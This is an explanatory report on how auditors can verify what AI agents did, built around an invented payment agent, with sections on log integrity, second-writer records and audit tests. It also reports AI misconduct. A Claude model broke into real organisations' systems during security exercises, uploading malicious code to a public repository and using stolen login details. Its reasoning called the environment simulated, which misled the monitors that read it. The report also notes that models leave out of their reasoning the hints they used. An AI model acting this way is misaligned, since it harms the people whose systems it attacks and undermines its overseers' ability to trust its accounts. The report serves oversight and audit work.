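Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the payment agent wrote at 10:04 that it had confirmed the supplier's account, that statement alone would not prove that it had. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which sets criteria for evidence of agents' conduct, distinguishes claimed verification from actual verification. The evidence of a check is the call to the supplier file and the result it returned.

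It is harder to tell which facts influenced a decision. Researchers often test this by planting a hint and checking whether a model that follows it also mentions it. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

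Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 more recent models, all with openly available weights. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or through a tool. Among answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the model's reasoning recorded a decision to do so. All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

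This is a problem for auditors because a payment agent gets invoices, emails and bank details through tools. But the experiment was about opinions, not account numbers, so its rates may not apply to payments.

An omission does not make the whole explanation false. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful on other measures. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) adds that agents carry out the decisions they state but fail to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An agent's text may therefore be a better guide to what it was about to do than to why.

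Auditors should not count on this evidence improving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of advanced models. It concludes that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

The written reasons are still worth keeping because they can lead an auditor to a document the agent used, or expose a claim that the tool records contradict. But if the only evidence of a sanctions check is the agent's statement that it ran one, the auditor should treat the check as unproven.

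### When an agent explains away the evidence

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the code, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

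The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it largely took such statements at face value and attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief. It withdrew that interpretation in September. Anthropic now thinks the reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and accepts that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own words.

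The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

They also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the code, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack about as often as before. It stopped trying to upload the code by the original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated alternative.

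If the model had attacked because it believed that nothing was real, more doubt should have made it attack less. The replays are therefore evidence against its stated reason, but they do not settle what it believed. Anthropic considers its analysis of the model's internal activity only weakly suggestive. Anthropic was also investigating its own product and relied heavily on AI graders, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

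The incident is a hard case for the four conditions. The statement that there was no internet access was false from the start, so it never went out of date. The model received it before acting, and nobody had replaced it. The statement would fail the conditions only if a policy required evidence of isolation taken from the network itself, such as a blocked test connection, instead of a sentence in the instructions.

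A policy for serious actions should therefore also cover evidence that conflicts with a premise without formally replacing it. *StateWise* (2026), a system that checks an agent's stored information before the agent acts, looks for newer or conflicting evidence and blocks the action while an essential premise remains unresolved. Suppose a company tells its payment agent that it is working in a test system, and the agent then receives a genuine confirmation from the bank. Under such a rule, the agent would have to stop until somebody established whether it was in a test system. If it made another payment before then, an auditor could use the times of the confirmation and the payment to show that it had broken the rule, without having to decide what it believed.

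Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. The model had correct information about the target but no authority to attack it.

The order in which an auditor reads the records can also matter. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and serious recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the environment as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. An auditor can guard against the same error by first using the tool results to work out what information the agent had, then reading its explanation.

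## Which records can be trusted, and who must write them

Reading an agent's tool results before its explanation protects an auditor only if the log accurately records those results. The harness usually writes that log, and if it left out a payment or recorded a sanctions check that never ran, the log could still look orderly. An auditor therefore has to find out who wrote a record as well as what it contains.

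### The fields a record needs

An auditor needs roughly the fields below to check the authority and evidence behind the £48,000 payment. The fields can be in several logs, as long as a shared identifier connects them.

| Field | Content for the payment | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | One reference in the harness's log, the authorization server's log and the bank's ledger | Whether entries in different logs concern the same payment |
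| Agent and principal | The agent's own identifier, the company, and Osei as the person who asked | Who acted, and for whom |
| Action details | Payee, account, amount and invoice | Whether the grant covered this payment |
| Grant | Its contents, and each grant above it in the delegation chain | Whether the power reached the agent and no link passed on too much |
| Status of the grant | Start, expiry and any revocation | Whether it was in force |
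| Approval | Who approved, the exact details on the screen, and the system that recorded it | Whether a person approved this payment or a different one |
| Supporting evidence | Source and version of the supplier record and sanctions check, and when the agent read them | Whether the information was current |
| Versions | Payments policy, model, tool descriptions and controls | Which rules applied, and whether anybody had assessed this agent |
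| Outcome | The bank's confirmation or refusal | Whether the payment happened |
| Times | When the company authorised the payment, when the agent sent it and when it took effect | The order of events |

Published lists cover parts of this. The minimum fields in the draft on agent identity include the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the tool, the authorization decision, the time and any revocation, according to a related draft submitted to the IETF. The seven fields omit the recipient and the facts the agent relied on. The related draft would fill a different gap. Its later IETF revision describes a signed permit that fixes the exact content of a request before the agent sends it, and a closure record with a hash of what the agent then sent. If the payee changed after Osei's approval, the closure record would not match the permit.

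*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has the fullest list. Its system records eight fields for every event: the action the model proposed, the policy check, the human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code and the chain of delegation. Separating the proposal from what ran matters for the same reason as the permit. The sources carry content hashes, which would show which supplier record the agent used, but an auditor would also need the supplier file's edit history to tell whether somebody had replaced that record by 10:05.

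Separate fields also make a log much easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched logs of simulated incidents for policy checks, all the results of a structured search were relevant, compared with about 1% of the results of a text search.

A company's monitoring software may not already collect all this. Many products follow OpenTelemetry, a shared set of conventions for software logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI have no field for a human's approval or for the action it covered, according to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*. Such fields may still be added, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026.

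When a record is written also affects how far it can be trusted. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises compliance guidance that a system should create each record when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it after the whole job is finished. A summary that the agent writes at the end of the day is more like the agent's own account of its work than a log.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information and some providers' contracts forbid logging it. Since written reasons are weak evidence of what an agent relied on, a company could reasonably keep them for a short time as leads and focus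 on the other fields.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside checkpoints

Most logs marketed as "tamper-proof" use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry before it. In a simplified example, a log contains three payments, and the software calculates each entry's value by multiplying the previous value by seven, adding the payment in thousands of pounds and keeping the last two digits.

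| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12,000 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | £48,000 | 12 × 7 + 48 = 132 | 32 |
| 3 | £30,000 | 32 × 7 + 30 = 254 | 54 |

If somebody later changes the second payment to £18,000, its value becomes 02 and the third becomes 44. The stored values are 32 and 54, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the change. Real systems use the same structure,

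h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ r(n)),

where r(n) is the nth entry, ‖ means joining two pieces of data and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. With the toy rule it is easy to find a different payment that gives the same value. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The chain alone does not stop an insider who can rewrite the whole log. He can change the payment, recalculate everything after it and store 44 as the final value. A digital signature makes this harder because only the holder of a secret key can produce one, though anyone can verify it. But if the team that runs the agent holds the key, that team can sign the rewritten log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a signature shows the signer stood by the record but does not show that the action happened.

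To detect an insider's changes to the log, the company sends the latest chain value, here 54, to somebody it does not control each evening. If an insider then rewrites the log so that it ends in 44, it will no longer match this outside checkpoint. The checkpoint protects only entries made before it, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for an undetected change.

Who should hold the checkpoint depends on who might dispute the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audit. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service. A public blockchain is worth the trouble mainly when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. In their tests on simulated workloads, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show readers different histories,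 with no false alarms.

An auditor checking one payment doesn't need the whole log if the log is stored as a Merkle tree. The tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the company supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which is the size *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports.

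*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a check before the agent acts. The harness signs a commitment to the details of each tool call, and the call waits until the user's own software has verified and stored that commitment. A company could not later delete the call from its records without creating a mismatch with the user's copy. However, the procedure runs inside the harness, so it would not expose a harness that skipped the procedure and made the call anyway.

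Suppose the agent makes a fourth payment, of £25,000, and the harness never logs it. The chain still ends in 54, the signature is valid and the outside copy matches. These checks protect integrity, which means that nobody has altered the stored entries, but they don't establish completeness, which means that the log received every relevant event. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their system. A chain also doesn't make its entries true, so if the harness records £48,000 for a payment of £84,000, the chain will preserve the wrong amount.

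### Why an agent's own log cannot support a claim about every action

Zhao turns this point into a short set of proofs about claims such as "every payment the agent made in March had a valid grant".

The model assumes two kinds of writer. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out actions but never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, or second writer, is a system outside the agent's control, such as a bank or an authorization server run by another team. It keeps its own accurate record of the actions that pass through it, and the audited party cannot alter that record.

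Zhao uses the term "world" for one possible history of the month and the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The central lemma compares two worlds. In the first, the agent makes payments a and b, both with valid grants. In the second, it also makes payment c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is therefore the same in both worlds, and a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in each. "Supported" would be wrong if c happened, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

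A single exception, by contrast, is enough to disprove the claim. Suppose the bank's ledger shows that the agent made payment c, and the authorization server's log is complete for the period but contains no grant for it. If both records are accurate, the agent made the payment without a grant, and the claim is false no matter what other records the company has lost.

Three corollaries follow, each of which describes a situation in which no sound rule can return "supported".

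*Coverage.* An auditor cannot support the claim if a bad payment could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads. Adding one unlogged payment without a grant to any situation where the claim is true would make the claim false but leave those records unchanged, so the lemma applies.

Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each payment and its details. The claim that every payment was authorized cannot be supported unless independent records show such an approval for each one. If they don't show an approval, the same records could exist even if nobody had given it. Partial records have the same problem. If the authorization server shows that Osei approved £48,000 but not which account she approved, its record would be the same if she had approved a different account from the one that was paid.

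*Integrity and completeness.* Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries cannot make up for gaps in what the log covers. An unlogged payment changes none of them, so they all pass verification whether or not the payment was made.

These results give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a record to support a claim. For example, an independent record of payments through one bank does not support a claim about all payments if the agent can also use a company card.

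The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous. If it is wrong, an auditor who finds an offending payment only in the agent's log cannot be sure the payment took place, so a finding of contradiction should rest on the bank's ledger. The corollaries still hold, because allowing invented entries only adds to the histories an auditor has to rule out. The assumption about independent writers is harder to drop. If a second writer makes mistakes, or the operator can quietly edit its records, every verdict that depends on that writer is weaker.

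### When the harness writes a false log

Zhao's argument needs no experiment, but it doesn't show how often real logs fall short or whether a careful reader would notice. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both. The title refers to the courtroom rule about second-hand statements, which the paper applies to any record that only its writer vouches for.

One study examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None had one. Three kept an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no comparable record. A language model judged the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the standard. No human checked these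 verdicts, and the sample excludes closed-source products such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log kept by one harness, a coding tool called aider, and made aider falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

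Logs can also lose material when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved logs lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model requested, with gaps in 19 of the runs. Of the study's 365 unaltered logs, 33 had gaps or mislabelled entries that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent, so the problem may be rare elsewhere, but a reader could not detect it from the logs alone.

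### What careful readers notice

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Three AI models then read the logs and answered questions about what had happened. Volunteers did the same for samples of the logs.

The models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. A log can therefore help an engineer find out what went wrong even if nobody can check it.

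The models were worse at judging their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and say whether anything other than the agent's own words supported them. A mechanical rule then identified who had written each passage. The share of citations that the models said had such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share the rule found. The rule was itself lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the citations led to something written outside the harness.

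Dai and colleagues also copied 115 logs and carefully removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Readers saw each original and its altered copy in separate sessions.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Claude was the best at telling altered logs from clean ones, but it missed about half of the alterations. It was no better at noticing large changes than small ones.

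The 28 falsified aider logs gave a similar result for omissions. When asked directly whether each log was faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek was more suspicious of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones. Training or more time seems unlikely to fix this, because a reader with only one account has nothing to compare it with.

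### Comparing two accounts of the same run

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second writer at two points that a harness cannot avoid. One part records every message between the harness and the model, and the other records the programs that start and the files that change. Both write to a ledger outside the harness, protected by a hash chain and an outside timestamp. A short program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions, much like matching a cash book to a bank statement. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the log, while those found only in the log were invented or rewritten.

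The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false logs. The harder tests presented one unfamiliar log at a time, without the original, as an auditor would see it.

| Test | Alterations reported | Clean logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New logs from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| Logs from three harnesses running GPT-5.5, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

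The comparison needs a list of exemptions because a harness legitimately adds some text of its own, and the two figures in the first row come from two versions of that list. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the comparison flagged 37 clean logs. They then extended the list after seeing those logs, which reduced the number to one but made it a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate. The second test avoids this problem because they committed to the rules before any of the logs existed. The comparison also flagged every clean log that they paired with the ledger from a different run, which shows that it was not simply too lenient to flag anything.

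They later ran the other two harnesses under the same fixed rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean logs. In another test, an AI model with access to the rules tried to add 100 false entries, and the original comparison caught 65. A stricter version, repaired after the first half of the test, caught all 50 attempts in the second half but raised a few false alarms on one harness.

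The ledger can also be wrong if it records activity in only one place. In another test, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it wrote in its log, so the record of messages also contained the false result. The record of programs showed that the test had failed. It identified all 11 such cases and raised no false alarms in 14 runs where the harness reported the result accurately.

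These results are strong, but they cover only five harnesses doing short coding jobs for one operator. The ledger relies on that operator being honest, and the researchers made most of the alterations themselves. Nobody has yet run the same test on a payment agent that works for months across a dozen systems, where matching entries would probably be messier. But in any setting, a hash chain cannot expose a record that was false when first written, a finding that agrees with Zhao's proof.

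### Where a second writer can sit

Most companies already have some second writers, because their agents act through other people's systems.

| Second writer | What its record can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment system | The account, the amount and when the money moved | Who acted, if the agent uses a person's login; why; payments through another bank |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, the attachment's hash and the delivery | Messages by another route; which program used a shared account |
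| Authorization server | Grants, approvals and revocations | Whether the action happened; whether the person who made the grant had the power to |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | Whether the tool results were true; what the harness did with the reply; work by other models |
| Gateway for tool calls | Each call that passes through it, with details and the decision | Calls that go round it; what the receiving service then did |

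No single source can show both that somebody authorised the £48,000 payment and that the money left. The authorization server can show the first, and the bank can show the second. Neither can show which version of the supplier file the agent read, so that record has to come from the system that holds the file.

Independence is also a matter of degree. A mail gateway run by the company's IT department is outside the agent team's control, which may be enough for an internal auditor. A regulator who suspects the company needs records written by someone the company can't instruct, such as the bank. Zhang's design, which puts the log in a small trusted program beneath the agent, stops the agent from altering its history. It doesn't stop an owner with full control of the machine from doing so, unless someone outside also holds checkpoints.

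The model provider can sometimes fill that role. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in their GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. A company that plans to rely on these copies should find out what the provider keeps, how long it keeps it, and whether an auditor can get it.

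A gateway can also block any action that it cannot record. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an access-control system in which an action goes ahead only if infrastructure outside the model produces evidence of it. If the evidence store fails, the agent stops. This is probably the right choice for payments, but a company may not want every harmless file search to wait for an audit log. The design also assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway, the approval service or the evidence store.

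A more ambitious idea is for every service an agent calls to sign a receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares the service to a notary, who was present at an event but works for neither side. The service records the type of action, the result, the time and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The agent and its operator never hold the signing key, so they can't forge a receipt.

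Figuera acknowledges that receipts have weaknesses. They cover only calls that reach a participating service, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Services also have little reason at present to issue them. Banks are an exception because they keep ledgers for their own purposes, so payments are among the easier agent actions to audit. By contrast, an agent that edits internal documents may leave no record outside the organization.

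### Measuring the records as a whole

A company with many agents needs a way to tell, before a dispute arises, whether its records are good enough. Nian and colleagues define measures for each of their five conditions for auditability.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the required fields for each |
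| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, including retries, approvals and handovers; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies an auditor can decide from the record; delay before a violation comes to light |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
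| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; cost of verifying it |

The integrity levels are no protection (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) and signed (3). Aider's false logs were hash-chained, and a signature from the same harness would have raised them to level 3 even though they would still have been false. A board that sees "level 3" in a report should therefore also ask about the other dimensions.

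An omission should show up under action recoverability, whose first measure is the share of payments that the log contains. To calculate that share, the company needs the total number of payments. It can't get this total from the log, so it needs the bank's ledger or a record kept by another second writer.

Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on what scores are good enough. A company might reasonably demand a complete record of payments but accept gaps in its record of web searches. Their Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure form, has one question per dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. Their answer to the sixth for Aegis, their firewall, is that it has no built-in way to recover.

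Measurements of Aegis suggest that keeping good records need not slow an agent noticeably. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply, so a user would not notice the added delay.

Of the 617 security findings in six open-source projects, 269 were critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept the model's input without checking it. Such a tool can carry out an action nobody intended and still produce a well-formatted record of it.

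Nian and colleagues also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Their method places a faint statistical pattern in each agent's text as the model writes it, which someone with the key can detect later. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. When all identifying details were removed, that fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 4% or less for other methods. The method can identify which agent wrote a passage, but it cannot show whether anyone authorised what the agent did.

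### What it costs to keep the evidence

If the company's agent makes 3,000 payments a day and logs ten events for each, Bindschaedler and colleagues' system would add less than 6 gigabytes a year on top of the content itself, at 512 bytes per event. It would also add about 48 microseconds per event. At their price of $2.30 per 100,000 events, outside checkpoints on a blockchain would cost about $250 a year, so a company that can afford the agent can also afford the extra storage and checkpoints.

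A full second account takes more storage. The ledger in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checked, and used 2.78 times in practice because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step. Passing messages through the ledger added about a millisecond per call. Both additions are modest, and the larger burden is likely to be the staff time needed to connect systems that nobody designed to share an identifier.

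Privacy is the more serious constraint. A complete record of what passes between a harness and a model contains everything the agent read, including invoices, employees' bank details and customers' emails. Keeping a second copy doubles the number of places it can leak from. OpenTelemetry's conventions omit message content by default for this sort of reason. That is sensible for debugging, but it may leave an auditor without the details of a payment.

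The mail gateway can keep a hash instead of the attachment itself and still show that the attachment matches the one Osei approved. But a plain hash conceals very little when there are few possible values. A computer can hash all 100 million eight-digit account numbers within minutes to see which one matches. Encryption is safer for short details like these.

Encryption also lets a company disclose some records without revealing the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. This requires the company's cooperation. An auditor or court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read everything in it.

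Different people also need to see different parts of the same record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest separate views linked by one action identifier. An auditor might see the grants and policy versions, while a supplier whose payment went astray might see only that payment, who was responsible for it and how to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail, and found a clear account of monitoring in 37 but of independent checking in only 4. The systems described may have unpublished checks, but a buyer relying on the documents would not know about them.

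For the second writer, Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For payments, these fields are the payee, account, amount, time, grant and approval, and not the agent's whole conversation. The company therefore has to decide in advance which questions it will want to answer. If it later needs to know whether hidden text in an invoice misled the agent, the short record won't help. A fair compromise is to keep the short record for as long as a dispute could arise, and the invoices and messages for a shorter period.

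Retention periods have to match across systems. If the bank's ledger goes back seven years but the authorization server deletes its log after 90 days, an auditor who looks at a payment from last year will find the payment but no grant of authority for it. Without other evidence of the grant, the auditor must return a verdict of "undecidable". A company that deletes an invoice but keeps its hash can still test a copy that the supplier produces. Once every copy is gone, no one can recover the invoice's contents from the hash.

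## How an internal auditor tests agent actions

An internal auditor can check a whole month of an agent's payments if they can get both the agent's log and another system's record of the same payments. The example here is an invented company's audit of its accounts-payable agent for October 2026. Auditors already take most of the steps in this audit when they check payments made by people, but an agent leaves different records and can fail in different ways.

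### Listing the agents and fixing the claim

The auditor first needs a list of every agent that can pay anyone, with a named owner for each. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a seven-step audit that begins with such a list. The list covers each agent's identity, delegation chain, tools, credentials, memory and the systems it acts on. The paper proposes checking it against the system that issues identities, the store of passwords and keys, and the gateway's settings.

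The auditor should ask for every identity that existed in October, because a list of the agents running today may be incomplete. In another of its hypothetical cases, ISACA describes an agent that creates hundreds of short-lived identities, which have no owner and disappear before anyone reviews them.

At the example company, the identity system lists three agents with access to the bank, but the bank lists four sets of credentials. The fourth belongs to a trial agent whose owner left in August. The agent made no payments in October but could have, so the auditor reports it and includes its credentials in the search for payments.

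KPMG and IIA Singapore's *The Agentic Opportunity*, a guide for business leaders and auditors, recommends appointing "entitlement gatekeepers", people with the authority to let agents carry out transactions. Before reading the logs of an agent that makes payments, an auditor can ask who its gatekeeper is. If nobody knows, there is probably a problem.

Next, the auditor and management agree on the claim and the decision rule:

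> Every payment that the bank accepted from the company's agents in October 2026 met version 6 of the payments policy. When the bank accepted each payment, an unrevoked grant covered the payee, account and amount, and everyone in the delegation chain had the power they passed on. The agent had read the payee's account number in the supplier file within the previous day, and the file had not changed since. The company had checked the payee against sanctions lists within the previous 24 hours.

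They also agree on which record to treat as authoritative for each part. The bank's ledger shows the payments, the authorization server shows the grants and revocations, and the supplier system shows who read each supplier's details and when they changed. The company that runs the sanctions checks keeps its own record of them.

Another auditor should review these choices. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which compares a companion agent's descriptions of itself with its logs and source code, argues that deciding what would establish a claim is a judgement that also needs checking. For example, if the authorization server did not record revocations, no test could show that the grants were still in force. The auditor should report that gap at once rather than test thousands of payments first.

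Professional standards support this order of work. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require internal auditors to identify criteria before they evaluate an activity. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information, allows practitioners to accept a job only if the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Neither standard specifies which records an agent must leave.

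### Finding every payment

The auditor now needs the full population, meaning every payment that the claim covers. The auditor should take it from the bank's ledger, obtained straight from the bank if possible, and not from the agent's log, which may be missing some payments.

The PCAOB oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company and when the auditor obtains it directly. Internal auditors don't have to follow AS 1105, but it is one of the most practical texts available to them.

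Often the company downloads the bank's file and passes it to the auditor. AS 1105 then requires the auditor to understand where the file came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. Skipping it would be unwise in an audit of agents, because the file is the main check on the team that runs the agent, and somebody on that team may have downloaded it.

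A genuine file can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that collected copies of web pages as evidence and had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the copy stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the software would read. A bank export can have the same fault if the software stops at, say, 10,000 rows.

For each file, the auditor should record whether the export finished, what it was meant to include and what somebody left out. If a record lacks this information, Ghanem and Al-Bander would not let it support any conclusion beyond what it shows.

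In the example, the bank's ledger lists 4,121 payments that were made with the agents' credentials and accepted by the bank in October. The company uses only this bank and gives its agents no payment cards. If an agent had another way to pay, the auditor would also need a record of those payments, or would have to narrow the claim.

### Matching the log with the ledger

The auditor matches the payments in the harness's October log against the ledger one by one and finds seven differences, even though the log's total of 4,120 payments is only one fewer than the ledger's.

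| Result | Payments | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In both records | 4,117 | Identifier, payee, account and amount agree |
| Only in the bank's ledger | 2 | The agent sent them late on 30 September, and the bank accepted them on 1 October |
| Only in the bank's ledger | 2 | The harness failed to log them during a network fault on 21 October |
| Only in the log | 2 | The bank refused them |
| Only in the log | 1 | The agent sent it on 30 October, and the bank accepted it in November |

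The auditor has to match the log and the ledger in both directions because each direction tests something different. Working from the log to the ledger tests occurrence, meaning whether the payments in the log took place, while working from the ledger to the log tests completeness, meaning whether the log contains every payment. Zhao takes this distinction from ISA 315, an IAASB standard on identifying risks in financial statements.

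Five of the seven differences are harmless. The claim covers payments by the date the bank accepted them, so the audit should include the two payments from 30 September but not the two refused payments or the one accepted in November. Payments near the end of a month often cause such differences, so the auditor should collect a few extra days of both records.

The harness never logged the remaining two payments. They are genuine and stay in the population. Their missing entries are also a record-keeping failure that nobody would have found from the log.

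The auditor should match entries by their shared identifier and then compare the details. Amount and date are not enough, since the agent may pay several suppliers £480 on the same day. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. Likewise, a payment log without account numbers might have the same number of entries as the ledger but not show that a payment went to the wrong account.

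### Testing authority and currency

The auditor then applies the decision rule to each payment. Authority and supporting evidence get separate verdicts. This is the test sheet for three of the payments:

| Test | Payment 0417 | Payment 1932 | Payment 2764 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, and when the bank accepted it | £48,000 on 6 October at 10:05 | £31,500 on 14 October at 11:20 | £7,900 on 21 October at 15:32 |
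| Harness's log | Agrees with the ledger | Agrees with the ledger | No entry |
| Grant | Covers the payee, account and amount | Covers the payee, account and amount | Covers the payee, account and amount |
| In force at the time? | Yes | No: a manager revoked it at 10:40, and the complete grant log shows no other | Yes |
| Limits of those who passed on the power | High enough | High enough | High enough |
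| Supplier's account number | Agent read it at 10:04; no change since | Agent read it at 11:18; no change since | Not known: the supplier system's log has a gap from 15:25 to 15:35 |
| Sanctions check | 06:10 that day | 06:10 that day | 06:10 that day |
| **Authority** | Supported | **Contradicted** | Supported |
| **Supporting evidence** | Supported | Supported | **Undecidable** |
| **Payment as a whole** | **Supported** | **Contradicted** | **Undecidable** |

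The agent no longer had authority to make payment 1932, although the payment went to the right supplier for the right amount and the supplier had delivered the goods.

Payment 2764 also went to the right account. The supplier file's history shows the same account number all month. However, the policy requires the agent to have read the file within the previous day, and the network fault interrupted both logs that could have shown whether it did. The auditor must therefore record the verdict as undecidable and name the missing record, which is the supplier system's log for those ten minutes.

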